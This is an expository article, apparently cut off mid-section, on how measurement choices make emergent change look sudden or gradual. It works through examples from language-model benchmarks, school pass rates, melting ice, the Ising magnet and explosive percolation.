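# How the choice of variables and measurement scale makes emergent behaviour look sudden or gradual

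## What it means to call a change sudden

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a system shows as a whole but its separate parts do not. A crystal is rigid, although its individual atoms are not, and a flock of birds turns together, although each bird reacts only to those near it. Scientists in many fields follow such behaviour as a system grows, cools or learns, and they often report that it appears suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have reported the same of large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. On some tests, scores stay near zero across several model sizes and then climb steeply. How sudden any of these changes looks depends partly on the system and partly on how researchers measure and plot it.

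### Control variable, observable and resolution

Drawing a graph of change involves three choices: a control variable, an observable and a resolution. The control variable is the quantity on the horizontal axis, against which the reader judges the change, such as temperature, months of schooling or the computation used to train a model. The observable is the quantity on the vertical axis, such as a density, a pass rate or an average prediction error. Resolution is how finely the change is recorded, which includes the number of parts in the system, the interval between samples, the number of individuals or trials behind each average, and the number of items in the test.

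A control variable can be more complex than its axis suggests. Temperature is a single number, but Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the "scale" on the horizontal axis of language-model graphs stands for a huge body of interdependent text, the interacting parameters of a network in training, or both at once. Two models at the same point on that axis can differ in many respects.

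Choosing the observable takes knowledge of the system. For transitions between states of matter, physicists look for an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and non-zero on the other. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept from physics to computer science, notes that finding the right one often took the kind of insight that wins Nobel Prizes. Language model researchers have no equally established quantity. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an ability as an average score, and the definition specifies the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the scoring rule. A claim that arithmetic "appears" at a certain size is not well defined until someone specifies all three.

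The effect of a test's resolution is harder to notice. Suppose a model solves 2% of problems of a given kind. On a 20-item test it will score zero about two times in three, and the lowest possible score above zero is 5%, so a slow climb from 1% to 4% will mostly look flat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, accordingly lists larger test sets and many more samples per model among the ways to make performance more predictable. Averages can also hide change. Zhao gives the case of a benchmark that mixes easy items with hard ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the score on the easy half falls from 90% to 70% while the score on the hard half rises from 10% to 30%. The average stays at 50% throughout. Once the easy half stops falling, the average begins to climb, although the hard half is improving exactly as before.

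How sharp a change can be also depends on the size of the system. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, observes that three, four or ten particles whirling about each other do not define a rotating plate or a football. An atomic nucleus has a strictly definable shape only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Phase transitions become mathematically sharp in that same limit, while in any finite sample they are slightly smoothed.

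### A break, a steep rise and a surprise

Someone who calls a change sudden may mean that the value jumps discontinuously, that it rises steeply, or that nobody predicted the rise. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

An observable has a discontinuity at a point if it approaches one value as the control variable nears that point from below and a different value from above. No finite set of measurements can establish this alone, because a steep smooth curve will always fit between two neighbouring points. The case for a discontinuity has to come from theory, or from showing that the gap between the two values persists as the sampling gets finer and the system larger.

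A steep rise is continuous, but a large share of the total change happens within a small share of the plotted range. How small that share is depends on the range chosen. A rise that takes three months looks nearly vertical on a graph covering a century and gradual on a graph covering one school term.

Whether a curve is surprising depends on what the forecaster knew and how they extrapolated. *Emergence* discusses discontinuity and unpredictability as separate features, and notes that physicists found most new states of matter by luck. A change can be discontinuous but predictable. For example, citizens gain the full right to vote on a particular birthday, and no one is surprised. A phenomenon can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the slope of a curve. Anderson recalls that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone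 explained it. The difficulty was in getting from the laws to the phenomenon.

### Where steepness comes from

A little calculus separates the contribution of the system from that of the measurement. Let x be the control variable, g(x) the underlying state of the system at x, and f the rule that turns this state into a recorded score. The observable is then

y = f(g(x)),

and the chain rule gives its slope:

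dy/dx = f′(g(x)) · g′(x).

The factor g′(x) is how fast the system itself changes, and f′ is how much the scoring rule magnifies a small change in the system. A graph of y against x shows only their product. If a pass rate climbs by 40 percentage points a month, the learners may be gaining 2 marks a month, with each mark adding 20 percentage points, or 20 marks a month, with each mark adding 2. Telling these cases apart requires a second measurement, either of the state g or of the same state under a different f.

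Such comparisons have given mixed results for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of models, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps, while others also appear in continuous metrics and inside the network. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests the effect of the scoring rule by replacing exact-match scoring, where an answer counts only if every symbol is right, with the largest prediction error on any single symbol of the answer. The largest of several continuous quantities is also continuous, so this score cannot introduce a break that the individual errors lack. Models trained on addition still fell into two clusters under this score, so the exact-match cut-off could not have been the only cause of the clustering.

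Redrawing an axis also changes f or x, within limits. For example, a score might grow in proportion to training compute: 0.1% at 1 unit, 1% at 10, 10% at 100 and 100% at 1,000. On an ordinary compute axis, this is a straight line. On a logarithmic one, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the line is almost flat for the first two thirds and makes nine tenths of its rise in the last third, even though the system is the same.

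Stretching an axis cannot create or remove a break in a curve. Let h be any continuous, strictly increasing relabelling of the vertical axis. If y approaches 20 from the left and 60 from the right, then h(y) approaches h(20) and h(60), which differ because h is strictly increasing. If y has no break, neither does h(y), because a continuous function of a continuous function is continuous. The same reasoning applies to the horizontal axis, but not to replacing one control variable with another. For example, melting ice stays at a single temperature while it absorbs heat, so temperature and heat are not stretched versions of each other.

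A cut-off can make a gradual change look sudden because it is not continuous. If a test records every score below 50 as zero and every score of 50 or more as one, a smooth rise from 49.9 to 50.1 appears as a jump from zero to one. A cut-off can also hide a jump, because it gives the same value to all scores on the same side of it. A learner whose score leaps from 20 to 40 overnight is recorded as zero both times.

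### A pass mark turns steady learning into a steep rise

Consider a class whose hidden average score rises by exactly 2 points a month. The pass mark is 50. Individuals vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, which places about two thirds of them within 2 points of it. The pass rate is the share of the bell curve that lies above the mark,

pass rate = Φ((m − 50) / σ),

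where m is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and Φ(z) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Zhao writes the general form as the probability that a continuous hidden score exceeds a threshold. The table gives the pass rate, to the nearest whole per cent, in five successive months and for four different amounts of spread.

| Average score | Spread 2 | Spread 1 | Spread 0.5 | No spread |
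|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | all or none |
| 52 | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 54 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a spread of 2, the pass rate rises by 14 percentage points in the first month, 34 in each of the next two and 14 in the last, even though people learn the same amount each month. In the chain rule, g′ stays at 2 points a month, while f′ grows from under 3 percentage points per point of score when the average is 46 to 20 when the average reaches the mark. f′ is largest then because that is when the most people are scoring just below the mark.

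The pass rate rises more abruptly when scores are less spread out, even if no one learns any faster. The climb from 2% to 98% takes four months with a spread of 2, two months with a spread of 1 and one month with a spread of 0.5. With a spread of 0.1 it takes about six days, so an observer who tests once a month could not distinguish it from a break, but one who tests every day could. All these curves are continuous. The pass rate breaks at every resolution only if the spread is exactly zero, because everyone then has the same score and the whole class crosses the pass mark together. Zhao defines a candidate for emergence by the same pattern, in which smooth curves for finite systems approach a limit that contains a sharp change. Anderson's infinitely large sample has the same form.

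American schools have faced this problem because federal law made the percentage of "proficient" pupils the main measure of progress. REL Midwest's *Knowing Who Is Proficient Isn't Always Sufficient* (2021), a brief based on a talk by the statistician Andrew Ho, describes a school in which every pupil improves by the same amount. The proficiency rate rises by 5 percentage points under one cut score and by 17 under another. In a second example, two groups of pupils improve equally, but the gap between their proficiency rates shrinks by 7 percentage points or widens by 6, depending on the cut score. In a third, the rate stays at 24% even though many pupils improve greatly and a larger number fall behind. The examples use constructed curves, not data from real schools, but the same arithmetic applies to any test with a pass mark.

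The hidden score can sometimes be recovered. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, describe the standard method, which applies the inverse of the bell curve to each pass rate. For the class above, it turns 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% into roughly −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the mark, which again form a straight line. The method assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, or that some common rescaling would turn them into such curves. Real data often violate this assumption. In the national assessment of American pupils, for example, the method yields very different trends at the "basic" and "proficient" cuts.

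Ho and Reardon also raise a deeper problem. To call the hidden score steady, we have to assume that 2 points mean the same amount of learning at 46 as at 52, and educational testers can seldom defend that assumption. Plausible rescalings of a test can change the measured gap between two groups by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The straight line in the example is therefore an assumption that would need to be justified in practice.

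In the same example, whether the jump is a surprise depends on what the observer knows. An observer who has seen pass rates of 2% and 16% and extends the line will expect about 30% next month, and will get 50%. An observer who knows the average scores, the spread and the pass mark will expect 50%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cautions that researchers may pick out the smooth measure only after they have seen the abrupt one, in which case they could not have used it to predict the jump. The paper adds that people usually care about the abrupt measure. If a hospital hires only candidates who pass, its supply of new staff does rise sharply, and the smooth rise in average marks helps the hospital only if someone was tracking it beforehand and knew how to convert it into a pass rate.

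### Two meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" is also confusing because it has one meaning in physics and the study of complex systems and another in much of the literature on language models. Anderson's essay is the usual source for the older meaning. He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. He argues that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own concepts and research.

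Krakauer and colleagues turn this into a minimum requirement. An emergent property must permit a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones, and the shorter description must still predict what the system will do. Their example is a fluid. A molecular account has to track the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. They say explicitly that emergence in this sense does not require an abrupt change.

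The newer meaning comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it (quoted by Krakauer and colleagues). Strictly, this definition is about absence and unpredictability, but later authors have mostly read it as describing a sudden jump. Krakauer and colleagues report that a recent survey covers around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities.

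Neither meaning implies the other. Anderson's examples include a new property that appears gradually. The ammonia molecule, a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second, so it keeps no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts a tenth as often. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate, and it no longer makes sense to expect inversion in a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms. Somewhere along this series, without a sharp break, molecules acquire a lasting asymmetric shape, a property chemists depend on.

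For the opposite case, Krakauer and colleagues imagine a program that works only once its last control loop is in place. Its performance jumps when the programmer adds the loop, but this gives no simpler description of anything. The pass rate in the example above is an even plainer case. The two meanings can coincide, as they do when a liquid freezes. Krakauer and colleagues list rapid or discontinuous change as one of five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when the term applies.

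They conclude that a jump in a language model's test scores cannot by itself establish emergence in the older sense, because that depends on what has happened inside the network. One of the candidates they examine involves no jump and no increase in scale. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found in it an internal representation of the board. Even this case is unsettled, because another group judged the supposed model of the board to be a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network uses the representation to choose legal moves is weak.

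## Ice and magnets: one transition seen through several variables

### Melting ice

Heating one gram of ice from −10 °C takes about 2.1 joules per degree until the ice reaches 0 °C. The temperature then stays at 0 °C while the ice absorbs about 334 more joules and melts. After that, each degree takes about 4.2 joules. The 334 joules are the latent heat of melting, and would be enough to warm a gram of liquid water from 0 °C to about 80 °C. Joseph Black introduced the concept of latent heat in the eighteenth century when he distinguished heat from temperature.

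A graph of the gram's energy against its temperature therefore has a break at 0 °C. The values on either side differ by 334 joules, however close to 0 °C the measurements come. Plotted against heat, the same process looks quite different. If q is the heat in joules that the gram has absorbed since it reached 0 °C, then

melted share = q / 334.

The fraction of ice melted rises in a straight line with the heat added, reaching a tenth after 33 joules and half after 167.

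Both graphs are correct. Each mixture of ice and water has its own position on the heat axis, but all the mixtures share a single point on the temperature axis, so the straight line becomes a vertical step. Stretching an axis could not produce this step, because it would keep the mixtures at separate points.

The temperature graph does not show the mixtures of ice and water, or how long melting takes. A 100-watt heater needs almost an hour to melt a kilogram of ice at 0 °C, but someone who saw only the step might expect the block to turn to water the moment it reached that temperature. The heat graph does not show that all the melting happens at one temperature, or that it is abrupt locally. Halfway along the line, the container holds half ice and half water, and no material in a state midway between them. A small probe frozen into the block would record a density of 0.92 grams per cubic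 centimetre until the melting front passed, and then 1.00. The line is smooth because it averages over many small regions that melt at different moments.

The position of the jump can also depend on whether the temperature is rising or falling. Clean water often stays liquid well below 0 °C before it freezes, so a graph recorded during cooling may show the jump at a lower temperature than one recorded during heating.

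### A magnet with an exact solution

Ice is hard to calculate from its molecules. Physicists have an exact solution for a much simpler system, the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. Bhattacharjee and Khare (2008), in *Fifty Years of the Exact Solution of the Two-Dimensional Ising Model*, trace it to Wilhelm Lenz, who wrote it down in 1920 and gave it to his student Ernst Ising. Each site of a square grid holds a spin s, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). With no external magnetic field, the energy of an arrangement of spins is

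E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours and J is a positive constant. A pair that agrees contributes −J and a pair that disagrees contributes +J, so the energy is lowest, at −2J per spin, when all the spins point the same way. At temperature T, each arrangement has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Aligned arrangements dominate when T is low. When T is high, the disordered arrangements win because there are so many more of them.

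The order parameter is the magnetisation per spin, m, the sum of all the spins divided by their number N. In *Scale invariance, fractal dynamics, and critical exponents at the phase transition*, De Lima (2026) credits Lev Landau with introducing the idea of an order parameter in the 1930s.

Ising himself solved the one-dimensional chain, found no transition, and wrongly concluded that there would be none in two or three dimensions either. Lars Onsager published the exact free energy of the infinite two-dimensional grid in 1944. Four years later he wrote a formula for its magnetisation on a blackboard at Cornell, without a proof. C. N. Yang published the first derivation in 1952, after almost six months of work that *Professor C. N. Yang and Statistical Mechanics* (2010) ranks as the most formidable algebraic calculation in the history of the field. The formula is

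m = (1 − sinh(2J/kT)^−4)^(1/8)

below the critical temperature Tc, and m = 0 at Tc and above. Here sinh x stands for (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The bracket reaches zero when sinh(2J/kT) = 1, which gives kTc/J = 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269.

At half the critical temperature, sinh(2J/kT) is 2√2, its fourth power is 64, and the magnetisation m is (63/64)^(1/8), or 0.998. At 1% below the critical temperature, sinh(2J/kT) is about 1.013 and 1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/kT) is only 0.049, but its eighth root, m, is still 0.69. The magnetisation then falls continuously from 0.69 to zero over the last 1% of the temperature range.

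The eighth root makes the fall so steep. Close to Tc, the formula reduces to m ≈ (5t)^(1/8), where t = (Tc − T)/Tc is the fractional distance from the critical temperature. The temperature must therefore come 2⁸ = 256 times closer to Tc to halve the magnetisation, which drops below 0.1 only within two parts in a billion of Tc. If Tc were 1,000 kelvin, an experimenter who could set the temperature only in steps of a hundredth of a degree would record about 0.29 at one setting and zero at the next, and could easily mistake this for a jump.

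Some continuous transitions are less steep. Mean-field theory, an older approximation, replaces each spin's actual neighbours with the average over the whole system. It predicts that m vanishes as the square root of t, so the magnetisation is already down to about 0.17 at 1% below the critical temperature it predicts. Experiments agree with the exact result rather than the mean-field one when the material is close enough to two-dimensional. Bhattacharjee and Khare report that in 1974 experimenters found a material whose magnetisation followed the exact curve with only Tc adjusted to fit.

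### Four quantities at the same critical point

The free energy also gives the model's energy and its specific heat, the heat needed to warm it by one degree. The table lists both, calculated from the exact formulas, alongside the magnetisation. The energy is shown as a percentage of its lowest possible value, −2J per spin, and the specific heat is in units of k per spin.

| Temperature (share of Tc) | Energy | Magnetisation | Specific heat |
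|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 71% | 0.52 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 71% | 0 | infinite |
| 1.01 | 68% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 55% | 0 | 0.9 |

Someone who recorded only the energy would hardly notice the transition. Between 1% below Tc and 1% above, the energy changes from 74% to 68% of its lowest value, while the magnetisation falls from 0.69 to zero. The energy changes little because it depends only on whether neighbouring spins point the same way, and many still do above Tc. They form patches of up spins and patches of down spins, which cancel in the total magnetisation.

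The specific heat is the slope of the energy curve. It becomes infinite at Tc, but only logarithmically, so it rises by the same amount, about 1.1k per spin, each time the distance to Tc shrinks tenfold. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) recounts that mean-field theory had predicted a finite jump. Bhattacharjee and Khare write that no approximation reproduces the logarithm.

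Susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetisation responds to a weak external field, grows much faster. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011) gives the relation α + 2β + γ = 2 for power laws near a critical point, where α, β and γ are the exponents for specific heat, magnetisation and susceptibility. The specific heat's logarithmic growth counts as α = 0, and β is 1/8, so γ must be 7/4. Each time the distance to Tc shrinks tenfold, the susceptibility therefore grows by a factor of 10^(7/4), or about 56.

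The long-run average of m seems a natural variable to track, but on a finite grid without a field it does not show the transition at all. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so each arrangement is exactly as probable as its flipped version, and the average is zero both above and below Tc. Researchers who run simulations usually record the absolute value of m, as in *1/9 Magnetization Plateau in a Classical Kagome Ising Ferromagnet* (2026). On a finite grid, the average of this absolute value never reaches zero. At very high temperatures, where the spins are practically independent, it is 0.08 for 100 spins and 0.008 for 10,000.

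Theorists avoid both problems by applying a weak field, letting the grid become infinite and only then reducing the field to zero. If they reduced the field first, the magnetisation would again be zero. *Toeplitz matrices and Toeplitz determinants under the impetus of the Ising model* (2012) notes that, even for the infinite grid, the quantity Yang calculated is not by definition the physically fundamental magnetisation. Mathematicians had to show separately that the two agree.

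### First-order and continuous transitions

Physicists classify transitions by the behaviour of the free energy, whose derivatives give other quantities. In a first-order transition, a first derivative of the free energy is discontinuous. Energy and density both jump when ice melts, and the jump in energy is the latent heat. In a continuous transition, the first derivatives are continuous, but second derivatives such as the specific heat and the susceptibility typically become infinite. The Ising magnet's transition at Tc is continuous, so it has no latent heat.

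Landau's theory gives a simple picture of the difference. De Lima sets out its standard form for a magnet, in which the free energy near the transition is

f(m) = f₀ + Am² + Bm⁴,

with B positive and A proportional to T − Tc. The magnet settles at whatever m makes f smallest. Above Tc, A is positive and the only minimum is at m = 0. Below Tc, A is negative and the minima lie at m = ±√(−A/2B). They start at zero and move apart as the temperature falls, so the magnetisation grows without a break. In a first-order transition, by contrast, the free energy has two minima some distance apart, one for ice and one for water, say. At the melting point they change places as the lowest, and the equilibrium state switches from one to the other without passing through the values between. Landau's theory gives the mean-field square root, so for the two-dimensional magnet it describes the kind of transition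 correctly but gets the steepness wrong.

A single magnet can show both kinds of transition, depending on the control variable. Suppose an experimenter holds the temperature 1% below Tc and slowly raises an external field from slightly negative to slightly positive. The equilibrium magnetisation jumps from −0.69 to +0.69 as the field passes through zero, which is a first-order transition. If the field stays at zero and the temperature rises through Tc, the magnetisation falls continuously from 0.69 to zero. Above Tc, raising the field through zero produces no jump.

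Fluids behave similarly. Boiling is a first-order transition with a large jump in density, but the jump shrinks at higher temperatures and pressures. In the nineteenth century Thomas Andrews found that above a certain temperature liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide become indistinguishable.

### Why finite samples have no true break

All the infinities and breaks so far belong to infinitely large systems. For a grid of N spins, everything follows from the partition function,

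Z = Σ exp(−E/kT),

which has one term for each of the 2^N possible arrangements. Each term is a smooth function of temperature, and a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth. Every term is also positive, so Z is never zero and its logarithm is smooth too. The free energy is −kT ln Z, so neither it nor any of its derivatives can have a break. The argument covers first-order and continuous transitions alike, and no refinement of the measurements can get round it.

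A finite system can still have a very steep rise. Butterfield and Bouatta begin with a single spin in a field, whose average value follows a gentle S-shaped curve, tanh H, where H is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. If N spins at low temperature behave almost as one block, all up or all down, the average becomes roughly tanh(NH), which has the same shape but is N times as steep. They quote the physicist Leo Kadanoff's remark that a casual observer of a large system will call the change sudden, while an astute one will look closer, see a steep rise and perhaps conclude that the jump exists only in the infinite system.

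The theory of T. D. Lee and Yang explains the steepness. They treated the control variable as a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. Z can then be zero, but for a finite system all its zeros lie off the real line, at values no experiment can reach. As the system grows, the zeros become more numerous and approach the real line. In the infinite limit they reach it, and the free energy is no longer smooth at the point where they do.

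How fast the rounded region shrinks depends on the type of transition. *Plaquette Ising models, degeneracy and scaling* (2016) derives the first-order case from a model in which the whole system is always in one of two phases. The odds of each phase depend on the difference in their free energies, which is proportional to the volume V and to the distance from the transition. Doubling the volume therefore halves the range over which the system goes from mostly one phase to mostly the other. *Finite-Size Effects and Critical Behavior of the Deconfinement Phase Transition* also gives a width that shrinks as 1/V, with peaks in specific heat and susceptibility that grow as V.

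If we apply this two-phase estimate to ice and ignore surface effects, the odds of liquid against solid change by a factor of e (about 2.7) when the temperature changes by kT²/L, where L is the latent heat of the whole sample. That is about a tenth of a degree for 1,000 water molecules. For a gram it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ degrees, far too small for a thermometer to resolve. The jump in the energy of ice is therefore an idealisation of a continuous but extremely steep rise.

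In a continuous transition the rounding depends on the correlation length, the typical distance over which spins influence each other. It grows without limit as an infinite system approaches Tc. In a finite grid, the approach to a true singularity ends when the correlation length reaches the side of the grid. For the two-dimensional Ising model the correlation length is proportional to 1/t, so the width of the rounded region shrinks in proportion to 1/side. Once grids are large, doubling the side has these effects:

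| Quantity | First-order transition driven by temperature | Ising magnet at Tc |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the rounded region | divided by 4 | divided by 2 |
| Peak specific heat | multiplied by 4 | rises by a fixed 0.34k per spin |
| Peak susceptibility | multiplied by 4 | multiplied by 3.4 |
| Order parameter at the transition | gap between phases persists | absolute m falls by 8% |

The last two rows show how easily one type can be mistaken for the other. A factor of 3.4 is close to 4, and an order parameter that falls by 8% with each doubling takes eight doublings to halve, so it looks nearly constant over the few sizes that a typical study covers.

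### Estimating the infinite system from finite ones

Every simulation is finite, so physicists simulate grids of several sizes and extrapolate. In the simplest method, they find the temperature at which the specific heat peaks on each grid and plot it against grid size raised to the power that theory predicts. Extending the line to infinite size gives an estimate of Tc.

A more precise method uses a ratio that Kurt Binder introduced. In the version common for Ising magnets,

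U = 3/2 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (2⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over the simulation. If all the spins are aligned, m² is always 1 and U is 1. In a large disordered grid, m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ is three times ⟨m²⟩², and U is zero. The change from 1 to 0 becomes steeper as the grid grows. At Tc itself U becomes nearly independent of size, so the curves for different grids cross close to that temperature. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) shows such crossings for the Ising model and warns that in other systems they often drift with size, so that the crossing points themselves need careful extrapolation.

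*Quantum criticality with two length scales* (2016) tests the method on the Ising model, which has a known exact solution. Its simulations cover grids from 6 to 128 spins on a side, with 20 to 30 temperatures near each crossing, and compare each grid with one twice as wide. Theory predicts that the distance between the crossing point and Tc shrinks almost sevenfold each time the grid's width doubles. The test is demanding but also favourable, because the fit can be checked against exponents from the exact solution, which a researcher studying a new system would not have.

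Extrapolation can fail when the systems studied are too small or the researcher assumes the wrong rule. *Exploring different regimes in finite-size scaling of the droplet condensation-evaporation transition* (2015) measures the width of the specific-heat peak as a droplet forms in a vapour. Data from intermediate sizes alone would have suggested the wrong scaling law. The relevant size is the droplet's, which grows only as N^(3/4) in a three-dimensional system of N particles, so the transition sharpens more slowly than the simple 1/N rule implies.

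Researchers can also misjudge the type of transition. *Two dimensional Ising model with long-range competing interactions* finds the size dependence expected of a weak first-order transition in a model where earlier simulations, at other interaction strengths, had shown an apparently continuous one. The type of transition is still unsettled for some interaction strengths. Researchers made the opposite mistake with a transition in random networks, which they first classified as discontinuous but which is continuous.

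### Does emergence need an infinite system?

If breaks exist only in infinite systems and every real sample is finite, it is unclear in what sense a kettle boils. Physicists were already arguing about the role of the infinite limit in 1937, when Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals. The philosopher Craig Callender restated the puzzle in 2001 as four claims that cannot all be true:

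- Real systems have finitely many particles.
- Real systems undergo phase transitions.
- A phase transition occurs only where the partition function or free energy has a singularity, such as a break or an infinite slope.
- Statistical mechanics, working through the partition function, correctly describes phase transitions.

Callender rejects the third claim because he thinks it depends on reading the definitions of thermodynamics too literally. His best argument is that no observation requires a singularity. The theory of finite systems already predicts a change so steep that no instrument could distinguish it from a break, so the singularity is part of a convenient description and need not exist in the water itself.

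Robert Batterman, another philosopher, thinks the singularities are indispensable and correspond to something physically real. He compares them to the moment a drop separates from a dripping tap, when one body of water becomes two and the equations of fluid flow break down. His strongest argument concerns universality, the fact that magnets and fluids with quite different microscopic forces share the same critical exponents. Physicists explain this through the renormalisation group, a method that repeatedly replaces each block of spins with a single spin and rescales the result. This coarse-graining removes many microscopic details, and different materials approach the same fixed point, a description that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged. The correlation length is infinite at the fixed point for a critical transition but cannot be infinite in a finite sample, so the explanation seems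 to need an infinite system.

In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) accepts that the limit is useful but denies that it is physically real. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of a system's parts or of smaller systems, and reduction as deducing one theory from another. On these definitions the two are compatible. Taking N to infinity lets a physicist deduce a true singularity from the microscopic theory, and a singularity is novel compared with anything at finite N. But a weaker form of the same novelty, a very steep rise, already appears before the limit. He holds that only this weaker form exists in nature, since believing that a kettle contains infinitely many molecules would mean giving up atomism.

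He also denies that emergence always requires a singular limit, roughly one at which behaviour changes discontinuously. In one of his examples, Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel, the chance of red approaches one half for almost any way of spinning the wheel as its alternating red and black sectors become narrower and more numerous. This regularity is novel and robust, yet it emerges without a singular limit.

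Butterfield and Bouatta's account of finite samples also answers much of Batterman's argument. As a finite magnet approaches Tc, its coarse-grained descriptions move towards the fixed point while the correlation length is much smaller than the sample. They move away only when the two lengths become comparable, and the apparent infinities then become tall, narrow peaks. In an ordinary laboratory sample, this happens so close to Tc that it is well within experimental error. A finite magnet can therefore show the universal exponents by coming near the fixed point without reaching it. Batterman's argument establishes that the infinite system is the clearest way to explain universality, but not that the infinite system is real.

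Butterfield and Bouatta endorse Paul Mainwood's proposal for when to say that a finite system has a phase transition. Under this proposal, it has one if the free energy of the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. Mainwood also allows further conditions, for example that N be large enough or the free energy steep enough. These conditions are vague, as the word "boil" is, but they avoid the conclusion that four spins in a square undergo a phase transition.

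The proposal has drawbacks. Butterfield and Bouatta concede that most systems have no well-defined infinite limit. Even when a limit exists, it may not be unique. Under Mainwood's rule, a strip of Ising spins 10 wide and 1,000 long has a transition if the limit extends both its width and its length. If the limit extends only the length, the same strip, with the same measured curves, has no transition at any temperature above absolute zero, just as Ising found for the chain.

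## Explosive percolation: a network transition mistaken for a discontinuous one

### Percolation on a random network

Percolation theory studies how small connected pieces join into one that spans a whole system. For example, pores in a rock can join into a path for oil, and contacts between people can link up and carry an infection across a population. The simplest model is the random network that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi analysed in 1959 and 1960. It starts with N nodes and no links, and each step adds a link between two random nodes. A cluster is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along links. The control variable, t, is the number of links added so far divided by N. The observable, S, is the share of nodes in the largest cluster.

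In an infinite network S is zero up to t = 1/2 and positive afterwards, so it is an order parameter, like the magnetisation of a magnet. Its value solves the equation

S = 1 − e^(−2tS).

Each node has 2t links on average, and the right-hand side is the probability that at least one of them leads into the giant cluster. The giant cluster holds about 4% of the nodes at t = 0.51, 31% at 0.6 and half at 0.69. Just past the threshold, S is close to 4(t − 1/2), so it rises linearly from zero and the transition is continuous.

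The giant cluster starts growing early because random links are more likely to connect to large clusters. D'Souza and Nagler (2015) explain in *Explosive Percolation* that the chance of a random link merging two particular clusters is proportional to the product of their sizes. The largest clusters therefore soon merge, and the merged cluster absorbs most of the rest.

### The product rule and the claim of 2009

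In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether someone who could choose between two random links at every step could move the threshold. The mathematician Béla Bollobás suggested the product rule as the choice most likely to delay it. The rule works as follows:

1. Start with N nodes and no links.
2. Draw two candidate links at random.
3. For each candidate, multiply the sizes of the two clusters it would join.
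4. Add the candidate with the smaller product and discard the other, which may come up again later.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose one candidate would join clusters of 7 and 2 nodes, and the other two clusters of 4. The products are 14 and 16, so the rule adds the first. (A rule that compared sums would add the second, since 8 is less than 9.)

The product rule delays the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.888, and the largest cluster then grows far faster than in an ordinary random network. In *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks*, Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer (2009) reported that this transition is discontinuous. They simulated networks of N nodes, with N up to about 60 million, and counted the links added while the largest cluster grew from √N to N/2 nodes. In an ordinary random network this window is about 0.19N links, or 11.6 million for 60 million nodes. Under the product rule it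 grew as N^(2/3) and stayed below 2N^(2/3), which is about 300,000 links for the same network.

The product-rule window, divided by N, shrinks as N^(−1/3). If that trend continued however large N became, half of an infinite network would join up at a single value of t. The three researchers called their numerical evidence "conclusive", and most of the physicists who studied the problem after them agreed.

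The test soon gave the wrong answer for ordinary percolation on a square lattice, which is known to be continuous. Robert Ziff measured the same window there and found that it also shrank relative to the system as a power of the size. Bastas, Giazitzidis and colleagues (2014) call this a false positive in *Explosive Percolation*. Researchers at first blamed it on lattices that were too small. That explanation was reasonable at the time, but it could equally have applied to the product rule.

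Another piece of evidence had a similar weakness. In *Explosive percolation in random graphs*, slides that predate the refutation, D'Souza tracks the size of the largest cluster 0.0005 links per node past the threshold. Under the product rule, the cluster's share of the network grew with the number of nodes N, roughly as 0.001 × N^(1/3). That formula reaches 100% at a billion nodes, so the growth had to level off. A continuous but very steep curve would also produce such growth, because the curve is less rounded in larger networks.

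### An exponent close to zero

The first serious challenge came from da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*. They studied a related rule. At each step they drew two random nodes and kept the one in the smaller cluster, did the same with another two, and linked the two kept nodes. This rule in effect chooses the best of four possible links, while the product rule chooses the better of two, so their rule should hold back large clusters at least as strongly.

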